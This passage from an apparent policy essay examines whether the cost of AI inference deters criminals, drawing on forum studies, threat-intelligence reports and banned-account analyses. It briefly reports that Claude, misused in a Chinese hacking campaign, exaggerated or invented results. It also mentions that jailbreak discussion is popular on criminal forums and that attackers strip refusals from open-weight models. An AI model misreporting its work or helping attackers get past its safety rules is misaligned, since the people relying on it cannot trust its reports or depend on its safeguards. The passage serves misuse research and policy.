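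Reports of attacks can't measure how many people price deterred, however many reports there are, and this gap is the hardest to fill. Suppose 1,000 people would like to search for software flaws with AI. If price stops 900 of them, 40 pay and 60 use stolen access, the record will show that 60% of attackers used stolen access. The record would be the same if the group had contained only 100 people and price had stopped none of them.

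### Other reasons for slow adoption

Criminals may have been slow to adopt automated attacks for reasons unrelated to price, and many lack the skill. Sophos found people on underground forums selling API keys and access to several models, while other members asked for help with basic setup. Someone who has bought access but can't use it was not deterred by the price. Anthropic concluded from its analysis of banned accounts that the ability to organise AI agents, rather than technical skill, now separates dangerous attackers from the rest. But a beginner may find that ability just as hard to learn.

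Criminals also have reasons not to trust the tools. A breach of WormGPT, a chatbot sold for crime, exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription details of roughly 19,000 users. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that another such service, Xanthorox, claimed to have its own model but relied on commercial ones. In the Chinese campaign, Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented results, so the attackers had to check its work. Having to verify every stolen password by hand reduces the labour an attacker saves by using agents.

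Habit and companionship may matter as much as price. Hughes and colleagues found that people who join criminal forums value friendship and belonging as well as knowledge, so a chatbot that teaches hacking offers only part of what they want. According to Bitsight, elite members use "vibe coding" (having AI write code that one doesn't understand) as an insult, so a price cut won't persuade someone who would lose their friends' respect by doing it.

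Refusals hinder some attackers. Gemini refused one Chinese group's attempts to create forbidden tools, although the group used it several days a week for other work. On the forums that Bitsight studied, ways to make models ignore their safety rules were the most popular AI topic, and discussion of them grew by about three quarters, which suggests that refusals are not easy to avoid. Hughes and colleagues also found encouraging evidence that safeguards limit new kinds of harm. The more skilled forum members are moving to open-weight models, although these are less capable, and they modify some of them to remove the refusals.

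The simplest explanation is that older methods already work. Hughes and colleagues describe criminal businesses as small start-ups that grow until something stops them, such as competition for the same victims or difficulty turning stolen goods into cash. When one of these limits a business, cheaper inference doesn't remove it, so a gang that already steals more passwords than it can sell gains nothing from using agents to steal more.

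Price still seems to matter to attackers who want to use the best models heavily. The insiders in romance scams blamed the cost of tokens for the lack of full automation, and Google found that average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. Buyers would be unlikely to pay more for those accounts if free or open-weight models met their needs. Neither piece of evidence shows how many attacks would happen if the price were lower.

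AI companies could use records they already have to investigate whether price limits misuse. For each banned account, Anthropic or OpenAI could publish roughly how much inference it used, whether the user paid, and whether the account belonged to someone else. They could then check whether misuse that needs many tokens increased more after a price cut than misuse that needs very few. A rise in automated break-ins without a similar rise in phishing would be much better evidence that price had limited attackers than another list of remarkable cases.
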